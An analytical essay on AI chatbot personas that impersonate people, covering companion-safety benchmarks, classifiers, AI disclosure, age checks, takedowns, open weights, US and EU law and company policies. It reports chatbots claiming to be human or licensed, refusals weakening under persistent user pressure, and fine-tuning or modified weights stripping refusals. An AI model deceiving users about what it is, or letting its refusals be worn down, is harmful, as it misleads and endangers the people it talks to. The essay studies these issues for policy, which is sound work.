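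Companion chatbots have to keep refusing harmful requests throughout a conversation. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who pressed for harmful behaviour while another played a companion. They created 1,300 situations covering 13 kinds of harm, from sexual content to manipulation and control, and tested ten companion models on them at four conversation lengths. On average, 9.8 per cent of one-turn conversations became unsafe, compared with 28.1 per cent of seven-turn conversations. Some of the increase is because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. But 84 per cent of the unsafe seven-turn conversations went wrong after the first reply, so testing only that reply would have missed most of these failures.

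Luz de Araujo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Over conversations of more than 100 exchanges, their personas refused more of the harmful requests and became more like the same models without a persona. But their users asked interview questions or wanted help with ordinary tasks before making the harmful request, whereas Liao and colleagues' simulated users pushed towards the harm throughout. This suggests that users can weaken a model's refusals by persistently pushing for harmful content, but that a long conversation doesn't seem to weaken them by itself.

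The choice of model also matters a great deal. In Liao and colleagues' seven-turn conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely 5.4 per cent of the time and Qwen3-32B 57.9 per cent. None of their 13 categories was impersonation of a real person, so even the best score doesn't show that a model would refuse to impersonate someone, or that it would keep refusing. Muse, for example, stopped refusing.

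Strong training can make a model worse at legitimate fiction. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on dilemmas in which a character's values conflicted with ordinary ethics, such as whether a trade officer should report a minor violation that would delay an urgent shipment. Twelve models sided with the character less than half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 13 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 59 per cent. Claude's low rate is good news for someone worried about abuse, but Lai and colleagues treat such results as a defect and offer training to correct it.

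Novelists and game designers have reason to want this correction. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that five models all played immoral characters less well than moral ones. They also compared one model before and after training on people's preferences between replies, which developers often use to make models safer and more helpful. After the training, the model portrayed immoral characters much less faithfully and moral characters slightly more faithfully. A model that can't write a convincing murderer doesn't necessarily protect Vanniall any better, since a fan could ask it to make her kind and agreeable. Developers need to train against the specific misuse rather than against unpleasant characters in general.

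### A second model with a written policy

A company can also have a separate model read the conversation and check it against a written policy. This classifier can block a reply before it reaches the user, end the conversation or refer it to staff. It doesn't have to stay in character, so it may still work when a persona has weakened the first model's refusals. The company can change the policy without retraining either model. Wellyanto and colleagues recommend independent controls like this for personal copies because users can find ways around instructions in a prompt.

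*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such policies, using 1,000 generated conversations in ten areas, including fraud, privacy, defamation and sexual content. The conversations averaged about 13 turns. Each came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the 3,000 policies contained 61,699 different rules. The model had to name every rule that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

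At the first level, each rule stands alone, as "do not claim to hold a medical licence" would in a policy on personas. The second level adds exceptions and conditions. For example, a rule might permit imitations of politicians in labelled satire but forbid them if the conversation becomes sexual. The third level rewrites the policy in invented terms that the model has to learn from the policy itself, so it can't rely on what it already believes is unsafe.

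Each score below is the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of broken rules. OpenAI designed the model GPT-OSS-Safeguard to apply written policies.

| Model and task | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
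| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a strict standard because a single mistake made the whole answer wrong, and the easiest policies had about 16 rules each. If mistakes on different rules were independent, a model would need to judge each rule correctly about 96 per cent of the time to get all 16 right in 54 per cent of cases. A platform that only needs to know whether to stop a conversation may do well enough by spotting one serious violation. GPT-5.5's low scores therefore don't mean that it would miss half of all abusive conversations.

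The drop at the second level matters more for personas, because a sensible policy must make exceptions for satire, consent and historical figures. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked details that ruled it out. A model that did this with a persona policy might excuse a sexual chatbot of Swift because someone had labelled it a parody. Even with separate rules, models reacted to keywords. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated statements the chatbot had only quoted or denied as endorsements.

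GPT-OSS-Safeguard did far better when it was given one rule at a time, along with the other rules that affected it. However, someone has to group the rules first, and the classifier has to run once for each rule. Letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer also helped, mainly on the harder policies. Both methods cost money on every conversation, which is a serious drawback for a free companion app. The third level is deliberately artificial, since few companies would write a policy in a made-up vocabulary.

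General-purpose classifiers can also miss harms specific to AI companions. Liao and colleagues trained CompanionGuard on two examples from each unsafe conversation, a safe example that ends with the last acceptable reply and an unsafe example that adds the first unacceptable one. It scored 68.3 on macro-F1, which combines how many violations a classifier catches with how many of its flags are correct, and averages the result over the categories. The smaller GPT-OSS-Safeguard model scored 37.4 when given a policy covering the same harms. CompanionGuard learned from failures in Liao and colleagues' own simulations, so it might have less of an advantage on another company's chats.

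A classifier that reads the whole conversation could have detected that Muse's "fictional" performer began as a request for Vanniall. It could not have determined whether Swift had licensed a chatbot unless the company gave it that information. It would also struggle to detect an invented suitor whose messages are all friendly. The company whose model writes those messages can at least read them and the model's instructions, whereas WhatsApp cannot read them in transit because they are encrypted.

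### Reminders that the persona is a machine

The product can remind users that they are talking to an AI with a label or pop-up, or the model can do so by stepping out of character. A label doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but the persona can contradict it, an issue in the dispute over Character.AI's disclaimers. Users can also lose sight of a label, as happened when Meta's warning to Thongbue Wongbandue didn't stay visible.

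A spoken reminder that a persona is a language model conflicts with what many developers want from the persona. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to their assigned roles, includes instructions for a game villain who must never acknowledge the game or discuss safety rules. Under those instructions, a reminder counts as a mistake. Luz de Araujo and colleagues likewise gave lower marks for consistency to a persona that identified itself as a language model. Training a model to score well on such measures could end up discouraging honest answers about what it is.

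An instruction to stay in character does no harm when the persona is a villain in a game, because the player chose to start the game. The instruction needs an exception for users who sincerely want to know whether a person is replying. A model may have trouble recognising sincerity, but unnecessarily reminding a player that the villain is an AI does far less harm than falsely assuring a confused man that he is talking to a person when he is about to travel to meet them.

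People can sometimes tell that a persona is a model without being reminded. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models stayed in character less well as conversations went on, especially when users wanted practical help. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that the odd habits by which friends recognised their copy may naturally limit impersonation. This limit is weak, because the volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment explained such oddities away.

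Reminders address deception, so they would not have helped Vanniall. They can also fail against deception, because a scammer who controls the program between the model and the victim can remove a reminder before the victim sees it.

### Age checks

Age checks can apply to the user or to the person a persona portrays. A company can check a user's age by asking for a date of birth, inspecting an identity document or estimating age from the user's face or behaviour. Users can easily give a false date of birth. The other methods require adults as well as children to hand over private information, which is a particular worry on a service where people have sexual conversations.

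Fox 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026) reported that, at launch, Meta's feature excluded private accounts and those of users under 18. These exclusions depend on account details, so they don't protect a teenager with a public account who told Instagram she was an adult, or a small child who has no account and appears only in pictures on a parent's public page.

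Even an accurate check shows only who opened the account, and a child may later use a parent's phone. A model can still notice signs in the conversation. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 prompts. Some imitated children in trouble, including children who had become romantically attached to an AI. Others came from people trying to exploit a child, for instance by impersonating a trusted adult. Seven leading models gave unacceptable replies to between 2 and 58 per cent of the prompts.

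Checking the user's age would not stop an adult from getting help to pose as a child's teacher. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also told their automated judges to ignore any fictional or professional excuse if the reply would still help someone harm a child. This standard is sensible for a message the user could copy and send, but too strict for a novel that shows a child being deceived and gives the reader nothing usable.

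The benchmark excludes requests for sexual content about minors, so a low failure rate doesn't show that a model would refuse to play a sexualised child. A second parent who reviewed 30 of the prompts agreed with the first on 78 per cent of the verdicts, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one performs better than another.

### Notice and removal

If every earlier guardrail fails, the target can ask the company to remove the persona. Wellyanto and colleagues propose a takedown procedure modelled on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets copyright owners notify a website of infringing material and have it taken down. A person would file an "identity infringement" claim against an unauthorised copy, and the platform would remove it.

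Complaints give the company information that no filter has. Drew Crecente, for example, knew who Jennifer was and that nobody had permission to use her name. Removing characters only when someone objects also leaves most fictional characters unaffected. But an impersonating character has already been available by the time anyone complains, and the family has to find it. Removing one character at a time is also not enough when users can make several of the same person, as they did of Megan Garcia's son. After a successful complaint, a company could block new characters with the same name and photograph.

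The procedure would need a way to reject bad claims. A senator could report a satirical chatbot as an impostor, and a cautious platform might delete it without reviewing it. American copyright law lets people who post material contest its removal. A similar right would help satirists, but an anonymous harasser could use it to prolong the abuse. The platform could hide disputed characters, at least sexual ones, until someone had reviewed them, since a few days' delay would harm a satirist less than continued exposure would harm the target.

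None of this helps against a private conversation like the one Muse wrote about Vanniall, because there is no public character to report.

### When anyone can download the model

All these measures are easiest to apply when people use a model through a company's website or app. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its replies. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. Liao and colleagues mention SillyTavern, free role-play software that lets users combine a character description with a model on their own computer. A private setup like this doesn't have to include a creation form for a company to check, a classifier or an age check. The model's developer can't see the conversation and has nobody to send a complaint to.

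Downloaded weights include the model's trained refusals, which can work well. In *CompanionSafe*, the downloadable MiMo V2.6 Pro behaved unsafely in 7 per cent of conversations on average, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, which ByteDance keeps on its own servers, did so in 41 per cent. But the owner of a downloaded copy can change it. Zhao and colleagues' role-play training removed many of Llama 3's refusals even though it was meant to teach the model to imitate characters, and someone who wants fewer refusals can train for that directly. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) notes that modified versions of Google's downloadable Gemma 4 models are already public and are advertised as refusing less, so an operator may not need to do any training.

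A developer can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If it discovers that the model readily imitates private people, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. The developer also can't stop an operator from fine-tuning a copy on a former partner's messages, and the partner might learn of it only if the operator showed the results to someone.

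Downloadable models also have advantages for safety. A mourner can talk to a model that imitates a dead relative without giving the family's letters to a company. Researchers can test methods such as SaRFT, which requires access to the weights. A small platform can run GPT-OSS-Safeguard on its own computers instead of sending its users' conversations elsewhere. Keeping all weights secret would make these uses harder and would not remove the copies already in circulation.

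Companies can still limit some misuse of privately run personas when it involves their services. A website that hosts modified models can refuse to carry one advertised for sexual imitations of real people. A dating site can check whether a new member is a real person, and a bank can delay a large transfer to an account that the customer has never paid before. The delay works whether a trafficked worker or a language model is posing as the suitor, but it protects only the person being deceived. If a stranger imitates someone privately on his own computer, the person imitated has no company to ask for help.

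## What laws and company rules forbid

People imitated by a stranger can sue, but legislators wrote few of the relevant laws with conversation in mind. Most concern advertisements, sexual pictures or chatbots that users might mistake for people. A text persona of a real person can fall outside all of them.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Does it cover text? | What else must be true |
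|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's right of publicity | In force | The person whose name or likeness someone uses | Yes, if it uses the name | Commercial use |
| Take It Down Act (US) | In force | People shown in sexual pictures | No | Publication; a fake must look authentic |
| NO FAKES bill (US) | Not law | Anyone, living or dead | No | A replica, or a tool for making one, reaches the public |
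| California's companion-chatbot law | In force | Users, especially minors | Yes | For adults, a risk of mistaking the chatbot for a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Adopted in 2024, with August 2026 as the starting date | People who talk to an AI system | Yes | It isn't already obvious that the system is an AI |

### Using a name to sell something

California's right of publicity is the most useful of these laws to someone whose name is on a chatbot. *Civil Code section 3344* forbids knowingly using another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without prior consent, either "on or in products" or to advertise or sell something. That person can recover their losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. Since January 2026, someone who receives a court order to remove the material has had two business days to comply, unless the order sets a different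 deadline.

A chatbot sold as Taylor Swift uses her name even if it never shows her face. She wouldn't need to prove that it fooled anyone, so a notice that it is an AI would not by itself defeat her claim. But if a user created the character, a court would have to decide whether the platform also "used" her name, and whether it did so knowingly. Both would be easier to prove for the Swift chatbots that a Meta employee built.

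The law is much less help against a former partner, because a man who builds a copy of his ex-girlfriend from her messages and talks to it at home isn't selling or advertising anything. The section also exempts news, public affairs and political campaigns, which leaves room for much political satire.

A persona can evoke someone without using her name, as Muse's "Vee" did with Vanniall. The Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* explains that "voice" in section 3344 means a person's actual voice, not an imitation. It cites a 1988 case in which the singer Bette Midler sued Ford for hiring another singer to imitate her in an advertisement. Midler lost under the statute but won under California's separate, judge-made right of publicity.

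The game-show presenter Vanna White got a similar result in 1992, after Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a board like the one on her show. The court held that the robot wasn't her "likeness" under the statute but let her judge-made claim continue. By that reasoning, a company that sold "Vee" as a character could be liable even though it had changed the name. A single reply in a private chat is a less obvious commercial use than an advertisement.

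California has a separate law for the dead, which restricts commercial use of a "deceased personality" for 70 years after death. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) amended this law, which covers people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. Elvis Presley's estate could easily meet this test, but Drew Crecente would have had to argue that his daughter's name had commercial value, which has little to do with why he wanted the chatbot removed.

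### Publishing a sexual picture

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without their consent, but it covers only pictures and video. The images can be genuine or "digital forgeries", which must be so realistic that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish them from authentic ones.

To convict someone of publishing a forged picture of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher acted knowingly and without her consent. Her agreement to the creation of the picture does not count as consent to publish it. Prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to harm her or did harm her. Harm includes psychological, financial and reputational harm. The picture must not be a matter of public concern or show something that she had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

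The exception for commercial exposure could weaken protection for adult performers. A defendant might argue that a performer who sells nude pictures has already exposed whatever a fake nude shows. The better reading is that the exception doesn't cover a fabricated scene, because she never exposed it, but Congress could have made this clearer.

When the person is a minor, prosecutors do not have to prove a lack of consent, but they must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years. Other federal laws on child sexual abuse images carry much heavier penalties, and the Act does not apply to images those laws cover.

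*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal of a picture. They must remove the picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. A platform is not liable for removing a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, so it has little reason to leave a disputed one up.

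None of this would help a woman whose former partner published a sexually explicit chatbot transcript under her name, because a transcript is not a visual depiction. The Act might not apply to all the pictures that Meta's celebrity chatbots produced either, because its definition of an intimate picture requires nudity or sexual conduct, which a picture of a performer in lingerie may not show. It's also uncertain whether a chatbot "publishes" a picture by sending it to one user.

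### A right over digital replicas

The NO FAKES bill would give Americans a national right over imitations of their voice and appearance. Senators introduced the 2026 version in May, and the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

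The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation of someone's voice or visual likeness. People could sue those who knowingly made an unauthorised replica public or knowingly distributed a product designed mainly to produce replicas of particular people without permission. They would not have to prove deception or commercial use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's replacement text, also titled *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), still defines a replica by voice or visual likeness.

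Actors who license their voices to chatbot companies would benefit. A licence would have to be in writing, give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years during the actor's life. John Cena would then have had a clearer basis for objecting to sexual use of his voice, if his licence left it out. Parody and satire would be exempt unless they used the replica to depict sexually explicit conduct.

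The bill would not have helped Jennifer Crecente's family. The chatbot character of her used a real yearbook photograph and replied in text, so it contained no newly created voice or likeness. The right would also have expired, because Jennifer died 18 years before the chatbot appeared. It lasts ten years after death unless the heirs are still making public use of the person's voice or likeness, so a family that keeps a dead relative out of public view would lose protection sooner than one that sells the relative's image.

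Governments elsewhere have also focused on what people can see or hear. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed giving everyone rights over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* describes proposed Spanish legislation on the use of people's images, voices and likenesses, and laws in Peru and Colombia that treat using a deepfake as an aggravating factor in a crime. India requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual content within 24 hours of a complaint.

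### Telling users that a chatbot is a machine

Laws on disclosure apply to text, but they protect the person in the conversation, not the person being imitated. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) governs "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots and most characters in video games. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it is not. Most of the law's duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bass, Berry & Sims, an American law firm.

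Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Much may depend on the word "conspicuous". In Thongbue Wongbandue's conversation with Big sis Billie, for example, Meta's warning soon scrolled out of his view. The law also doesn't expressly forbid a persona from contradicting the notice, but a court could reasonably decide that a notice isn't clear if the chatbot then insists that it is real.

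Operators must also tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and by default remind them at least every three hours. For these users, operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

This restriction is narrower than the summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), which describes the law as requiring operators to prevent sexually explicit material. For text, the law mentions only a direct statement to the minor, and a written sexual scene between a fictional character and a 14-year-old user might not contain one.

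California has since amended these duties. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) records that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further bill on children's safety on 10 September 2026. It was one of a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Californian laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the 2025 wording probably still applied in December.

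Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design all systems that talk to people, not only companions, so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. A separate duty to label deepfakes applies to images, audio and video. Neither duty requires the consent of the person being imitated, so a labelled sexual persona of a real woman could comply with both.

European negotiators have also agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexually explicit content about people without their consent. The example in the Oversight Board's account is "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. This suggests the negotiators were thinking mainly of images.

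### When AI-generated sexual content shows missing consent

Company rules can protect people whom the law leaves out, but Meta's main rule against sexual content made without consent, like the law, concerns images. The rule led to a dispute between Meta and the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, but Meta can reject the rule changes it recommends.

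In September 2025, someone posted an eight-second Instagram video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a close-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it, and one of them told the Oversight Board that the video imitated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account, but the person behind the video kept making sexualised content with her image. Nobody at Meta reviewed the reports until the Board took up the case. Meta then left the video up for adults.

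Under Meta's policy, a post is non-consensual intimate imagery if it meets three conditions:

- The imagery is non-commercial, and someone produced it in a private setting.
- The person in it is nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose.
- There is a sign that the person did not consent to sharing it.

A vengeful caption, a police record, a media report or a complaint from the person shown would count as a sign of missing consent. Meta told the Board that the video would have broken the rule if the woman had reported it herself. The company said that without her report, it had no indication that she was "a real person".

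It was unreasonable to conclude this from her silence, because a woman who has left Instagram to escape sexual imitations is unlikely to be there to report the next one. Her friend had supplied the missing information, but Meta doesn't generally accept reports from friends because it can't verify that they speak for the person shown.

On 23 June 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It also recommended that when context shows a post is an "AI-generated sexualized impersonation" of a real person, Meta treat that alone as a sign that the person did not consent. The Board reasoned that such impersonation is "non-consensual by default". Reviewers would check the caption, comments and page title for evidence that the post portrayed a real person.

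The recommendation is narrower than one the Board made in 2024, which would have treated AI generation itself as a sign of missing consent in any nude or sexualised content. Under the newer version, a sexual picture of an invented woman could stay up if it met Meta's other rules. The Board also wanted users to be able to name trusted friends or relatives who could report imitations on their behalf. It rejected a scheme to search for people's faces automatically because of the privacy and bias risks.

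Meta lists the recommendation as "assessing feasibility" in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), last updated on 22 September, but does not think the new sign is "operationally feasible". Its main worry is removing content that people share willingly, such as an AI-generated picture that someone posts of herself in lingerie. Meta thinks it would be better to hide that picture from children than to delete it.

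This objection is stronger against the Board's 2024 recommendation than against the 2026 version. A woman who posts an artificial picture of herself isn't impersonating anyone, so the 2026 version should not cover her post. Meta's reviewers may not know who posted a picture or whether the woman in it exists. A friend's report would often help with both, and Meta is still considering whether to let users choose people to report for them. Meta could hide a disputed picture while it checks.

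The Board did not recommend a rule for chatbots, but its reasoning about consent would apply even more easily to some of them. An Instagram reviewer has to work out whether a picture shows a real person, whereas a user who asks Muse to play Vanniall in a sexual scene has already named her. The company could presume she hasn't agreed unless it has a record that she has.

The Board held that labelling the video would not be enough because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing such images, not only from deception. That reasoning is harder to extend to a private chat, which does no harm of that kind if nobody shares it.

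### Five requests

Meta's other rules on impersonation mostly cover accounts. The company told the Board that it bans accounts that pose as another person by using their name, image or likeness, and accounts that deliberately mislead people about who runs them. It acts against individual posts mainly when they involve scams, such as an advertisement that uses a famous person's picture without permission. The table lists these rules, those Meta has described to reporters and in Muse's terms, and the main legal limits in the United States.

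| Request | Main legal limits | Meta's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Satire of a politician | Few, if it isn't sexual or deceptive | Permission required in 2024; labelled parody accepted in 2025 |
| A copy of a private ex-partner | Commercial use of the name; impersonation meant to harm or defraud | No posing as them through an account, and no violating their privacy; private copies unsaid |
| A copy of a dead relative | Commercial use, if the relative's identity had commercial value | Unsaid in the 2024 permission rule, which concerned living public figures |
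| Sexual role-play in text as a living adult | No specific ban in the laws compared here | Muse allows adult conversation; use of a real person's identity unsaid |
| A persona that claims a professional licence | State licensing laws, as in Pennsylvania's suit | No misleading people about identity; licences unsaid |

Other companies have different rules and revise them often. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 banned impersonating anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure. A labelled parody of a politician or a family's copy of a grandfather would not break that rule. The policy also banned deceptive claims of expertise in fields such as health and law, which would cover a fake psychiatrist persona.

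OpenAI's October 2025 policy banned impersonation and any use of a person's likeness without consent that could confuse people about what is authentic. It also banned tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without a professional's involvement. A chatbot could break this second rule without claiming to be a doctor or mentioning a qualification. Neither this policy nor Google's made clear whether a user could privately talk to a labelled, non-sexual copy of a former partner.

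Character.AI's terms also banned impersonation in 2024, but whoever buys the platform will be able to write new ones.

Company rules differ most on sexual content. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 banned erotic chats altogether, and Google's banned content made for sexual gratification, so neither company needs to find out whether a person in a sexual scene is real or has consented. xAI's policy of January 2025 banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses but not all sexual writing. OpenAI banned non-consensual intimate "content", which can include text, whereas Meta's rule refers to "imagery".

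A complete ban on erotic conversation is the easiest of these rules to apply, but it also stops adults from writing erotica about fictional characters. A company that allows such erotica needs a separate rule for real people that explicitly covers text. Otherwise, a model or reviewer may assume that a ban on non-consensual imagery leaves sexual text about real people permitted.

### Minors, fraud and private sexual text

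Laws and company rules agree most closely on sexual content about minors. The major companies ban it, and consent is no defence under American law when the person in a sexual picture is a child. Federal laws on child sexual abuse images apply to visual material rather than text, but prosecutors have also used obscenity law against written stories. The agreement is fairly new on child users, since Meta's standards allowed romantic conversations with them until 2025.

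There is also broad agreement on fraud, which is a crime whether the lies are typed, spoken or filmed. In California, impersonating someone to collect money or property meant for them carries the same punishment as theft, according to a document from the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It is also an offence there to credibly impersonate a real person online, including in text, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. Neither offence covers a romance scammer who invents a suitor, because the scammer isn't impersonating a real person. General fraud laws do, since they punish lying to get money whatever name the liar uses.

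Real adults have the least protection against private sexual text about them. If a fan asks a chatbot to play Vanniall and keeps the conversation to himself, he has published no picture, deceived nobody and sold nothing. The Take It Down Act and the disclosure laws therefore don't apply, and NO FAKES would not apply either. Defamation law generally requires a false statement of fact to reach someone other than its target, and the fan knows that the scene is fiction. He could face a defamation claim if he posts the transcript as her real messages, or a harassment claim if he sends it to her repeatedly.

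Meta's legal position is weaker than the fan's because it supplies the conversation as part of a commercial product. Vanniall could argue that Meta used her name and identity to make Muse more attractive, and she wouldn't have to show that anyone else read the scene. Meta could answer that the fan chose her name and that a general assistant isn't a product about her. It could also deny having "knowingly" used her identity, since it's possible that no employee knew about the conversation. Vanniall therefore has an argument under the right of publicity, but a much less certain one than Swift would have against a chatbot listed under Swift's name.

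European data protection law may offer a stronger claim. It covers information in any form, including text, about an identifiable living person, and gives extra protection to information about someone's sex life. The law exempts a user's purely personal activities but not a company's processing. A performer in Paris could therefore challenge the company without accusing the user. The company would probably reply that an invented scene isn't information about her, but this is harder to defend if its model retrieved information about her and used it in the scene.

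## Why agreement on forbidden personas is hard to reach

Laws and company rules mostly forbid particular uses of a persona, which leaves gaps between them. Agreeing not to simulate certain personas at all might seem simpler. In the ethics statement of their 2023 paper on caricature, Cheng and colleagues condemned the use of simulations for impersonation and pornography, and suggested that people might reach "a consensus to avoid simulating certain topics, personas, and contexts entirely".

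They gave the sentence as an example of what their four dimensions could help people discuss, and wrote nothing more about it. They named no persona to forbid, didn't say who would have to agree, described no way of reaching a decision, and gave no evidence that people already agree. It would be unfair to criticise a passing remark as if it were a finished policy, but the idea is natural enough to be worth testing. The word "entirely" makes it demanding because it leaves no room for exceptions.

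### Comparing the cases

A list of forbidden personas would be easiest to write if the harmful cases shared a persona, topic or context. The table compares seven harmful cases. "Context" includes both where the conversation took place and the scene the model was asked to imagine.

| Case | Persona | Topic | Context | Deception | Target's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam | Invented suitor | Love, then investment | Private messages to a stranger | Yes | No target |
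| Emilie | Psychiatrist | Depression and medication | Role-play platform with a fiction notice | Claimed a licence | No target |
| Jennifer Crecente | Murdered teenager | Video games | Public character page | False biography, but openly an AI | None |
| Taylor Swift chatbots | Living singer | Flirting | Meta's apps, sometimes labelled parody | Often claimed to be her | None |
| Big sis Billie | Invented woman | Romance | Messenger, with AI labels | Claimed to be real | No target |
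| Muse as Vanniall | Living adult performer | Sex | Private chat | None | None for fans' use |
| Forum comment | A nonbinary person | Reading guitar music | Research simulation | None | No single target |

No column has the same entry for all seven cases. Two of the topics, video games and guitar music, are harmless in themselves. Deception is central to the romance scam but absent from the conversation with Muse. In four of the cases, there was no particular person to ask for consent.

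The cases are alike in that they can all harm someone who never agreed to the use of the persona. The scam can harm the person talking to the persona, Vanniall's case the target, and the forum comment a whole group. But a list of names can't capture this similarity, because it lies in how a persona affects people.

A complete ban on a persona would make sense only if four things were true:

1. The persona is harmful in every context.
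2. People can identify it before anyone uses it.
3. Enough people agree that it should be forbidden.
4. The uses lost are worth less than the harm prevented.

### One politician in four conversations

Suppose four people each ask a model to speak as the same serving senator. A comedian wants a labelled chatbot that answers every question with a donor's slogans. A political scientist wants to predict how the senator would answer 50 survey questions. A criminal wants a message asking her supporters for an urgent donation to his own account. A fourth user wants a sexual scene with her.

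The persona is the same in each case, but the reasons for objecting differ. The satire is valuable partly because the senator would dislike it. The survey simulation may be wrong, but it does little damage as long as nobody reports the answers as hers. Similarly, in a study included in Cheng and colleagues' overview of earlier work, GPT-2 simulated Supreme Court justices deciding cases. The donation message is harmful because it deceives people, while the sexual scene is objectionable even if it deceives nobody.

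Banning the senator as a persona would block all four uses of it, including the two worth keeping. It might not stop the fraud, because the criminal could pose instead as an invented campaign treasurer who isn't on the list of banned personas.

Other personas that might be forbidden also have legitimate uses. A history teacher might want students to question a dictator, and a novelist might need dialogue for a murderer. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, interviewed American parents and experts in developmental psychology about young people's real conversations on Character.AI. The characters included Michael Myers, the killer from the *Halloween* films, and participants thought some characters were inappropriate because they modelled violence. But the parents drew a comparison with film ratings, which keep children out of a horror film while letting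 adults see it, so they were objecting to children using these personas.

A sexualised child is the most convincing example of a persona that is harmful everywhere. Even this example combines a persona, the child, with a topic, sex. A child character without sexual content can appear in a bedtime story or in a test of whether a chatbot responds safely to children.

### Recognising a harmful persona in advance

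A persona's name is a poor guide to whom it represents. Yu and colleagues listed a Character.AI persona, a president called "Kamala Coconut", as fictional, but one of the experts took it for Kamala Harris and worried about how conservative families would react to what it told their children. Both descriptions are reasonable. A list of real names would also miss a look-alike such as Muse's "Vee".

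A persona's description may also reveal little about how it will behave. Participants in the same study complained that apparently friendly characters used language that sounded like grooming or abruptly became physically affectionate. One expert described a conversation in which a young user had only said they wanted to draw, and asked, "How did we get there?" Someone who checked that character's name and profile beforehand might have found nothing wrong.

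Tests of newer models show that a persona description controls behaviour only loosely. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models detailed profiles of invented people and set them everyday tasks that never mentioned the trait being tested, such as ordering dinner as a vegan persona. The best model acted in line with its persona in 84.7 per cent of 2,460 tasks, but performance depended on the setting. The median model kept to its persona's food preferences in 81.2 per cent of questionnaire tasks but only 49.3 per cent of chats, where the other speaker kept suggesting unsuitable choices.

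The benchmark result is a reason not to approve a persona based on its profile or a short questionnaire, because pressure from a user can change what the persona does. However, the benchmark didn't test abuse, and ordering salmon for a vegan is a harmless mistake.

An invented suitor is hard to put on a list of forbidden personas because the scam depends on what the operator does with the persona. For example, a company could use one of the personas from Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment to test a food delivery app.

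### How far people agree

A ban doesn't need unanimous support, and people who disagree about many things may still agree on the worst cases. None of the following studies was designed to determine which personas to forbid, so their evidence is indirect, but they show how much people differ when they judge what a model says or what it is for.

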